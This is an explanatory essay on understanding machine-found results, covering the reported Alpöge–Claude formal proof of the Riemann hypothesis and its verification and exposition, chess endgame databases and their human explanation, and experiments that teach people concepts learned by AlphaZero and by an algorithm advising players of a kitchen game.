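Alpöge said that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he said, and supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of the size of the prime sum. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary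 of them "might make zero sense".

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The main evidence for this comparison is Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he had an interest in praising it, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the company was about to make its stock market debut. But he also gave Claude credit for steps that he could have claimed for himself.

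The proof's correctness doesn't depend on Alpöge's honesty. By 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The code proves exactly this statement, according to two comparison programs.
4. Several independent checkers, two of them formally verified themselves, accept the proof.

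The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks without trusting him or Claude.

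Before these checks were complete, James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain, and warned that someone had to check that a Lean proof proves the intended statement. The comparison with Mathlib addressed that concern about as well as anyone could. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reached this stage in about a day, while the proof of the Kepler conjecture took 16 years from when Hales and Ferguson announced it.

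Early reports also included Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking and apologised. MeteoWeb still repeated the figure as fact in December. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* used it to estimate that a readable version of a later, shorter proof would take fewer than 1,300 pages. Neither number is reliable. Alpöge did acknowledge that the code contains many unnecessary developments, so its length is a poor guide to how complicated the mathematics is.

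### Why a limit on primes would be enough

The first readable descriptions of the proof appeared almost immediately. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it.

Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. When x is around a trillion (10¹²), a zero with real part 1/2 produces a wave about a million high, apart from a constant factor. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce one about 16 times as high, and the ratio increases with x. So if certain sums over primes stay below a limit close to √x, no zero can have a real part greater than 1/2. The zeros are also symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so a zero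 with real part 0.4 would require one with real part 0.6. Ruling out zeros on one side of the line also rules them out on the other.

The proof needs only an upper limit on the sums, and only on stretches such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, provided such stretches occur arbitrarily far along the number line.

Proving this limit is the hard part. The argument uses theta lifts, which turn one type of highly symmetrical function into another, in chains of about √x links, or about a million links for x = 10¹². Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. In its simplest form, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size has to be 0. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible, and combines this with limits on their size. The analogy explains the type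 of argument, but not how to construct the objects.

Rubinstein tried to explain more in a guide he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. He released a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide presents the proof in the style of classical number theory and derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces this bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. A reader can learn why the bound would imply the Riemann hypothesis and which hypotheses would imply the bound, but not why those hypotheses are true.

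### Cutting the proof down

Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. ITHome reports that one project, rh-trim, found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds tools, many of them from established theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically removing unused code shortened the proof by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with other Anthropic employees and Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the other, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Sernau said little about the method. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the division into modules had hidden, and then restructured the proof. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, which let him remove the material related to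 Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

By 26 November Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels had accepted it. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new version could run on an ordinary machine in one or two hours. This makes it far easier to experiment with the proof, for example by deleting a step to see what depends on it. But Claude wrote all the code and its documentation, and according to ITHome no mathematician had yet read the new proof in full.

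The rewriting therefore resembles Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture in its result, but a model did it. Hales learned new mathematics as he reworked his argument, whereas a model can make a proof much better without anyone learning by reworking it.

### Accounts for human readers

By about 1 December, there were also very long accounts in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz lists one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages by Naskręcki. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and compare it with the Lean code. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either account in full.

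A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević produced another account, which their faculty presented as the first of the whole proof written as an article for human readers. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of Alpöge's announcement, but they covered only 15 to 20% of the proof. The team had to uncover the logic of the main technical idea, the construction of a "theta tower", layer by layer. Dozens of AI agents worked on this for four days, while mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep them on track.

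He calls this more a feat of engineering than of mathematics. But the team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, a connection that the code didn't record. This is a modest example of what exposition adds, because placing an argument in the literature helps readers find the ideas behind it.

Slijepčević says that mathematicians already understand the key elements of the proof well, and that a professional could check all of it by hand, though this would probably take several years. He led one of these projects, so he may be somewhat optimistic. Even by his account, the proof has no short explanation, and he hopes to find a simpler one that mathematicians can grasp intuitively.

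On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz posted a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), which derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on the average of a sum over certain primes. She shows that it is enough to look at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, because any zero to the right of the line would still be detectable there. Holtz states in her abstract that the crucial arithmetic bound is "not derived here", although MeteoWeb presented the note as having made the heart of the discovery accessible. She shortened the route from the bound to the hypothesis, which Naskręcki had already counted among the well-understood parts, and put the bound itself in a cleaner form.

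In early December, then, readers could learn why a suitable limit on the primes implies the Riemann hypothesis. To learn why the limit holds, they still had to read either the code or hundreds of pages largely written by AI.

It was also unclear how much new mathematics the proof contained. In March Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares its approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. Zador isn't a mathematician, however, and generated his maps of the proof automatically. Slijepčević, who has looked at the theta tower more closely, thinks the most valuable ideas are probably inside it. It seems too early to judge the proof's originality while so few people can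 explain that part.

On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The extension is also formal code, and it assumes three outside results as axioms, which someone still has to compare with the published theorems. It suggests that the method is reusable, but it is weak evidence that anyone understands the proof or could reuse the method without a machine.

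### Certainty first, understanding later

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight, so Alpöge and Claude have not really produced one. This is compatible with Duede and Davey's earlier argument about transparent checkers, because one can know that a theorem is true without having a proof in this stricter sense. But then much of the disagreement is about the word "proof". Buzzard and the Lean and Mathlib communities agree with De Toffoli and Duede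 that an explanation was missing.

The argument for releasing the code first is that many people could start on the explanation at once. They knew that the theorem was true, so they didn't have to fear studying the proof for a year only to find a mistake. Within twelve days they had a proof less than a hundredth as long, several written accounts and a much clearer idea of which part was hard. This would probably have taken longer if Alpöge had waited until he could explain everything himself. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. The code doesn't supply such a dictionary, but it makes one easier to look for.

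Some of the drawbacks affect people who were already working on the problem. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a different proof without using AI. He released a 900-page draft on the same day as Alpöge, although he didn't consider it ready. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but mathematicians were still working through it. Masullo described its many imperfections as evidence that a human had been working through the proof all along. These imperfections may be the traces of difficulty that Tao finds useful. If the draft is correct, it could be easier to learn from than a polished AI account, even though Alpöge's proof was far easier to certify.

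Formal acceptance of either proof will take much longer. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, win general acceptance, and have been published for at least two years, so the institute could not consider an award before the end of 2028.

Tao recommends giving mathematicians less credit for being the first to solve a problem and more for digesting solutions. The events of November suggest that people would still compete to be first. ITHome quotes a developer who had finished about 70% of his own shortened proof when Anthropic published its version. He was using a $100 OpenAI subscription and a single AI agent.

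## Chess endgames that computers have solved completely

The code that proves the Riemann hypothesis is hard to learn from partly because it is long and relies on a lot of specialised mathematics. Chess endings with only a few pieces are much simpler. The rules fit on half a page, strong players have studied these endings for centuries, and an endgame database gives perfect answers, though it doesn't explain them.

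### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built an early endgame database for king and queen against king and rook. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, recalls in *Human Window on the World* (1985) that Thompson presented it in Toronto in 1977. Chess programs normally search forwards from the position on the board, but Thompson's program worked backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells Thompson's explanation of it. If White has the queen, it works like this:

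1. The program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces, along with whose turn it is. Friedel gives the total as 1.9 million, and Michie as four million.
2. It finds every position where Black is checkmated and labels it 0.
3. It takes back one White move from each of these positions, in every possible way, and labels the results 1. In these positions White can give mate at once.
4. It takes back one Black move from each position labelled 1. It labels the result 2 only if every legal move for Black leads to a position that already has a label.
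5. It repeats the last two steps with higher numbers until no new positions get a label.

Steps 3 and 4 differ because White needs only one winning move, while Black is lost only if every move loses. Each label is the number of half-moves (moves by one side) until the end if both sides play perfectly. To follow the table, White moves to the position with the lowest label and Black moves to the one with the highest.

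The highest label in this ending was 61, so White never needs more than 31 moves. Regan (2010), in *Can We Solve Chess One Day?*, adds that Thompson's original tables also counted a winning capture as an end point, so the 31 moves may end with White taking the rook. More than 90% of positions got a label. Most of the rest are draws, many because Black can immediately trade the rook for the queen.

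### Queen against rook

Friedel and Thompson challenged top players to win this ending against the database. The players said it was easy and then failed repeatedly. One of them, the grandmaster and US champion Walter Browne, started from one of the two positions that take the full 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. He still couldn't win the rook in time, and according to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, he conceded the draw after 45 moves.

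Browne then studied the ending and asked for another try. Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, dates the first game to 1978. In the second game, Rubery reports, Browne won the rook on move 50, the last one allowed, so he had learned enough to win but not to play perfectly.

DavidMMIX found that the last 16 moves of that win relied on repeated zugzwang. A player is in zugzwang if passing would be safe but every legal move makes things worse. The French master Philidor published an example in the 18th century. White has a king on c6 (column c, row 6) and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7. If Black has to move, the rook and king can no longer protect each other. For example, if the rook moves to b2 or g7, the queen moves to e5 and attacks the king and rook at once. Black's other moves also lose the rook or allow mate.

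If White has to move instead, the queen can use up a turn by giving check on e5, then on a1, and then returning to a5. Black's king has to step aside and come back, since any other reply loses immediately, so the same position arises with Black to move. A player who knows this still needs a way to reach the final stage, but doesn't need the table's entries to play it.

At a tournament in Brussels, Friedel got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to try the ending together. They failed too, though he admits it was a hurried attempt in the press room. Peter Leko, then a talented 14-year-old, failed against the computer while staying at Friedel's house. That night he worked out the winning strategy in his head, lying in bed in the dark. He announced at breakfast that he had found it, and then played it flawlessly.

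This is one story about a future grandmaster, and Friedel doesn't describe the strategy. But if Friedel remembers it correctly, a person can find a method for queen against rook overnight without a table. Leko did learn from the machine's defence that what he already knew wasn't enough.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Thompson asked John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine EG, which five-piece ending he should analyse next. Roycroft chose two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position in which the knight and king sit together near a corner. They claimed that the bishops usually win, but not if the defender can set up this fortress. Every authority since then had agreed. Roycroft had shown in 1972 that the bishops can force the defender out of the corner, but it looked to him as if the defender could rebuild the fortress in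 another corner.

EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) reported that the bishops win from the fortress too, and from nearly every other position, but that it can take 66 moves. Experts had been wrong about the fortress for over 130 years, although players knew that the bishops could win in practice. Keene, in *Brace of bishops*, recalls winning this ending at Alicante in 1975, at the end of a 17-hour game.

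Roycroft immediately tried to understand the win. He had Thompson print the best lines with every equally fast alternative listed beside each move, so that he could tell which moves were forced. From ten of these listings he identified five phases:

1. White spends 11 or 12 moves freeing a bishop that starts in the corner.
2. The defender takes another 14 or 15 moves to reach the fortress.
3. A known manoeuvre forces the defender out.
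4. For about 23 moves the defender keeps trying to rebuild the fortress and fails, and ends up at the edge of the board.
5. White wins the knight in roughly 12 more moves.

Most of these phases have a purpose that a player could remember, but the fourth has none beyond preventing the fortress. Roycroft wrote that its moves were in no book and showed at times "excruciating slowness and mystery". His list describes a perfect game, but a player couldn't use it to choose those 23 moves.

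Michie and his colleagues later worked with Roycroft to find out whether an expert could learn the ending from the database. Roycroft could consult the database's perfect answers, and he had help from inductive-learning programs, which look for rules that reproduce those answers using features an expert would recognise. Dubuque (1996) reports in *brute-force vs. intuition* that Roycroft came to understand the database, but only with enormous effort and the programs' help. This is a second-hand report about one person, and understanding an ending is easier than winning it against the clock. Still, most players know far less about endgames than Roycroft did and would presumably have struggled more.

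### The human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Michie argued that machine learning should also aim to produce results that users can understand. He thought an expert system, a program that advises people in a specialised field, should match an expert's decisions and be able to justify its own. He called the range of concepts people can use the "human window". A concept fits the window if a person can remember it and apply it using only mental calculation.

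The queen-against-rook table is too large for a person to memorize. Looking up a position takes almost no calculation, but the table has 1.9 million entries, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of patterns that Kahneman and Klein credit to a chess master. Anyone can learn the rules of chess, which in principle determine every entry in the table, but a player who used nothing else might have to look 61 half-moves ahead, which is too far for a person to calculate.

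Philidor's position fits within the window because a player can remember one arrangement of four pieces, the three queen moves that lose a turn, and the idea of attacking king and rook together, then work out the rest at the board. The size of the window also depends on the person, since an expert who remembers pieces in chunks can hold more complicated patterns in memory than a beginner.

### Wins that nobody can explain

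Michie thought a person might eventually understand, and perhaps even master, queen against rook. In a passage that Dubuque quotes, he was much more pessimistic about White's queen and pawn against Black's queen, with the pawn one step from promotion. In one winning line, the white king travels around the board more than once before the pawn can safely advance. Michie reports that qualified students of the ending doubted anyone would ever understand the detailed reasons for the king's route.

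Regan, an international master and computer scientist, gives a six-piece example close to a real game. In the ninth game of the 2010 world championship match, Viswanathan Anand had two rooks and a pawn against Veselin Topalov's queen. A little inattention from Topalov could have led to a position where White can force mate in 99 moves. The only winning first move is a sideways step by the king, which doesn't give check or advance the pawn. Regan says that neither he nor his co-blogger understands it.

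Much later in the same line, White's rook gives two checks and returns to where it started, leaving the same position but with Black to move. White's queen does the same in Philidor's position, where anyone can go through Black's moves and see what each one loses. Regan recognises the rook's manoeuvre as zugzwang, but he has no idea why it works. Recognising it hardly helps because mate is still more than 50 moves away.

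Regan reports a seven-piece position where White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture. The program found it on its 1,034th pass through the positions, after months of computing. Nobody has divided that win into stages, as Roycroft did for the two-bishop endgame, and doing so would only be a start toward understanding it.

### Turning tables into advice

The English grandmaster John Nunn did the most to make Thompson's databases useful to players. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he analysed more than twenty types of ending. He couldn't print millions of positions, so he looked for positions that would help players understand many others. Reciprocal zugzwangs, in which neither side wants to move because having the move leads to a worse result, were especially useful.

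The simplest pawn ending shows why such positions save so much memory. White has a king on c6 and a pawn on d6, and Black has only a king, on c8. If White is to move, the game is a draw. Advancing the pawn gives check, Black's king moves to d8 to block the pawn, and White must then abandon the pawn or leave Black without a legal move, which is stalemate. If Black is to move, White wins. For example, if Black's king goes to d8, the pawn advances to d7, Black's king must go to e7, and White's king goes to c7 and escorts the pawn to promotion.

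The pawn could also start one square further back, on d5, with White to move. If Black's king is on c8, White should advance the pawn, because this creates the reciprocal zugzwang with Black to move. If Black's king is on d8, the same advance turns the win into a draw, because Black moves the king to c8 and White has to move in the same position. White should move the king to d6 first. A player who remembers the zugzwang position can work out both answers by looking a move or two ahead.

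Nunn was interested in such positions before he wrote these books. In the 1983 issue of EG that announced Thompson's result, he corrected another analyst who had blamed Black's trouble on zugzwang when White was threatening to win. He gave an example of rook and pawn against rook in which White can win only by reaching the same position again with Black to move. He also named defensive set-ups so that players could recognise them. He called one in queen against rook the "third-rank defence", which Rubery considers particularly valuable in practice. Regan thinks players have to learn to break this defence before any short rule for winning the ending will work.

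It is easy to invent a reason for an answer after looking it up in the table. In a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn, two annotators praised a queen move that Thompson's computer later showed to be a blunder. The notes published by ChessBase explain that the queen had more scope where it stood, and that three king moves would have kept the win. But the annotators who praised the move surely knew that queens need scope. The explanation would be more convincing if annotators could also use it to find the winning moves in positions they hadn't looked up.

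Matej Guid and colleagues in Slovenia tried to make the search for reasons more systematic. They chose king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which White can win in 33 moves at most but which many club players never master. A defender who plays well can be mated only in a corner of the colour that the bishop controls, so White has to drive the king there. Guid and colleagues used argument-based machine learning, in which a program and an expert take turns:

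1. The program learns rules from positions whose correct answers come from the database.
2. It finds a position that its rules get wrong and shows it to the expert.
3. The expert explains why the right answer is right, for instance because the move shuts the king into a smaller area near the correct corner.
4. The program learns new rules that have to include this reason, and then looks for another mistake.

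Experts are better at explaining a particular move than at listing everything they know, so this method uses their time well. The program also finds the gaps in their explanations. The result was an ordered list of goals, such as giving mate if possible and otherwise confining the opposing king further. A player looks a few moves ahead and pursues the first goal on the list that can be achieved.

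To test the result, Guid and colleagues showed chess teachers sample games with instructions generated from these goals, and the teachers judged them suitable for teaching. Teachers know what pupils find confusing, so their judgement is useful evidence, but an explanation that seems clear to someone who already knows the ending can still confuse a beginner. A stronger test would be to give the instructions to players who can't force the mate and count how often they then manage it against perfect defence from unfamiliar positions.

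### Is there a short description to find?

People may fail to understand a perfect win because there is no simple explanation, or because nobody has thought of the right concepts yet. Dubuque conjectured that perfect play is essentially random and that an enormous database may be its own shortest description. Taken literally, this is false, because, as Regan points out, the rules of chess are a shorter description of every such database. Regan adds that unpacking a short description can still take an enormous amount of computing, and Dubuque also had limited computing resources in mind. The most plausible version of his conjecture is that some endings have no description that is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use.

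Regan hoped that a few rules could cover most of a table, with a separate list for the exceptions. This suggests a way to test the conjecture. Suppose ten rules get all but 10,000 of an ending's million positions right. If ten more rules reduce the exceptions to 100, the ending has a structure that people might learn. If ten more rules still leave 9,900 exceptions, people may have to memorise most of them case by case.

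A short set of rules that works would settle the question for that ending, but a failed search is evidence only against the concepts that people tried. Someone who had never heard of zugzwang would find positions like Philidor's full of unexplained exceptions, and learning that one idea would explain many of them. Proving that no such idea exists is much harder, because nobody can list every concept that a person might invent. Dubuque's view of an ending becomes more plausible as people and programs try more concepts on it without success.

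A database gives the fastest win, but a player needs only some win within the fifty-move limit. In the bishop-and-knight ending, that limit allows at least 17 more moves than the fastest mate takes, so the player can follow simpler rules. The rules must still ensure progress. Regan notes that programs can go round in circles if their tables record only whether a position is won, because every move that keeps the win looks equally good. A list of goals solves this problem if each goal brings the player closer to mate.

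Perfect play can also be poor practical advice. In drawn positions, Thompson's program sometimes gave away its extra material because the position was still a draw without it, whereas a person would keep the material and hope the opponent made a mistake.

The longest wins with two bishops against a knight take 66 moves even with perfect play. Thompson's results persuaded the World Chess Federation to allow more than fifty moves in some endings, but Regan recalls that it restored the usual fifty-move limit in 1992. Under that limit, even a player who understood the ending perfectly could only draw from the starting positions of these longest wins against the best defence.

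## Experiments that teach people what a machine has learned

An endgame database stores an answer for every position, so any concept that explains those answers has to come from a person. A neural network can't store every chess position and has to work in ones that never came up in training, so it may contain something closer to general ideas, including some that people lack. Researchers have to find these ideas before they can teach them to people.

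### Reading human concepts out of AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result. A search uses these outputs to explore continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in this network.

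Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to recover a concept from one of these lists. For example, players like to keep both bishops, because one moves only on light squares and the other only on dark ones. A probe for this concept works like this:

1. Researchers take up to 100,000 positions from human games and label each one 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 if not.
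2. They run the positions through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. They look for weights that turn these activations into a good prediction of the label, without changing the network.
4. They test the formula on positions that they did not use in step 3.

The formula has to be simple, because a complicated one might compute the concept on its own. McGrath and colleagues also probed the raw input and an untrained network. If a concept is much easier to recover from the trained network than from either of these, training must have made that information more accessible.

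The researchers tested more than a hundred concepts and could recover many of them, at least in part. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly, usually within the first ten of the network's twenty layers. The values the network implicitly gave the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books. Material (who has more pieces) became important first, followed by king safety and mobility. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, found a similar order by comparing games between versions from different stages of training.

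A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues could recover one concept, a measure of how the two sides' combinations of pieces compare, from early layers but not from the last layer they probed. The concept also had almost no influence on their prediction of AlphaZero's evaluations. Probes are also limited to concepts somebody thought to supply, and the later layers contained many patterns that McGrath and colleagues could not explain.

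A network can strongly favor a move because of chance in its training. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many players consider two replies for Black equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to one reply, and the remaining two gave nearly as much to the other. Someone who studied only one network could easily conclude that its favored reply was better.

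### Finding concepts that people lack

A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label positions for a concept that people don't have yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues replaced the labels with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected and rejected. They proposed this method in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

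Suppose a layer had only two activations. The selected line passes through (2, 5) and then (4, 3), while a rejected line passes through (1, 5) and then (2, 4). The first number is higher on the selected line at both steps, but the second number is not. A higher first number could therefore be part of what makes the selected line better. An increase in the first number is a direction on a graph with the two numbers as its axes. A list of weights, one per activation, describes that direction, and Schut and colleagues call such a list a concept vector.

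The layers they searched have 16,384 activations each. If v is the concept vector, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the selected and rejected lines, they look for the v with the smallest total weight that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Keeping the total weight small makes most weights zero, which removes activations that have nothing to do with the choice. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the selected line with several rejected ones that branch off at different points, which makes them less likely to find a meaningless vector.

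To find advanced ideas, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they used two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same vector fits AlphaZero's choice of line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

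The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the basic patterns in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept's vector better than the patterns from the grandmasters' games did, for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters.

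Both filters measure only indirectly whether people can learn a concept and whether it is new to them. The student was an earlier version of the teacher, so a concept that it picked up quickly could still be hard for a person. The novelty score is based on games, so it may miss ideas that grandmasters know but rarely get to use or don't trust enough to play.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all among the world's best players. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They got no names or descriptions for the concepts, and each grandmaster worked on different ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

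| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, from early in a game, the grandmaster who worked on it put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5. Black then drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, so White seems to have given Black a free pawn move.

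But the pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. Black castles, and after some exchanges in the centre White's queen stands on d4. When a black knight moves to g4, White takes it with a pawn and lets a black bishop capture the queen. White recaptures, having given up a queen (worth nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (worth six together). White has no immediate win, but Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable enough to give White the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

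The pawn's position could be used to test whether a player understands the sacrifice or is only imitating AlphaZero. A player who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to make surprising queen sacrifices would play this one with the pawn on either square, while a player who understands it would check where the pawn is. Schut and colleagues did not test the grandmasters on such pairs of positions, although their free-form comments suggest that they understood AlphaZero's plans.

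In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To describe the concept better, they estimated how its vector relates to named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster still improved from none of four puzzles to two of four on this concept, so people may be able to learn something from examples before anyone can put it into words. Intensive-care nurses similarly recognised infections without being able to say how.

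### How much the grandmasters' scores prove

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Without the three ties, eight of ten changes were improvements. Ten tosses of a fair coin give at least eight heads about 5% of the time, so chance could produce this result, though not often.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small. Even the least scattered results that fit their counts, with five concepts improving by two puzzles, three improving by one and two worsening by one, would have a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice the error, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the published error were correct.

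The cause of the gain is also unclear. The student networks had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had none. They may have improved because they got used to the format or noticed that the natural move was often wrong. Grandmaster 1's jump from zero to five would fit either explanation. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, but think this matters less for players at this level, who look for such moves all the time. A better check would have some grandmasters study equally surprising moves from unrelated concepts and then take the same final test.

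The puzzles also varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random to the first or last test, which is fair on average. But each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one easy puzzle could change a score a lot. They did not test whether the grandmasters could still find such moves months later or in tournament games. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right.

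### One tip for a kitchen manager

Experiments with ordinary people can be much larger. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, play a game in which they manage a kitchen. Players have to complete four burger orders as quickly as possible. For each burger, they assign a chef, a sous-chef or a server to chop the meat, cook it and then plate it. The chef is good at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. Players aren't told this and have to find it out by assigning tasks.

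To find the single most useful tip, Bastani and colleagues first recorded games by 355 people who had no tips. They then calculated how well the game would go, in every situation, if the player took a given action and played perfectly afterwards. This gave each action a value. For each candidate tip, the program went through the recorded games, replaced the player's action with the one the tip recommended wherever the tip applied, and added up the values. It selected the tip with the highest total.

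The most useful tip doesn't always correct the most common mistake. Suppose players make a plating mistake that adds one step in each of ten games, and a cooking mistake that adds five steps in each of four games. Correcting the plating mistake saves 10 steps in total, while correcting the cooking mistake saves 20, so the cooking tip is better.

New players then got one of four treatments at random: no tip, the program's tip, the tip that earlier players most often recommended, or a tip from a simpler program that just imitated common actions in perfect play. In one version of the game, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full kitchen. The program's tip was that the chef should never plate. Players given this tip averaged 22.5 steps in the last round, and 35% reached the optimum of 20, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

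In a harder version with 1,011 people, the chef left after two rounds and players had only the sous-chef and the server for four more. The program's tip was "Server should cook twice". With the chef gone, cooking delays everything else, and having the server do half of it frees the sous-chef to plate later. The tip sounds wrong because the server cooks very slowly and players had just learned to keep the server away from the stove. In the last round, 19% of the players with this tip found an optimal solution, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip took four rounds to do as well as those with the tip did in their first.

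Earlier players had recommended that the server cook once, which was the right change but didn't go far enough. New players liked this tip better and followed it more often, but it mostly matched what players without a tip were already doing. The simpler program's tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, was part of perfect play, yet players who got it did worse than those with no tip. That tip concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to gain much.

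Many players ignored the program's tip at first. One wrote that it "seemed counter intuitive since they're slow", struggled without it, then tried it and did better. Over the four rounds, the share of players who followed the tip more than doubled. Others tried it, did worse and stopped using it. None of the players knew where their tip came from, so a general distrust of algorithms can't explain why they rejected it.

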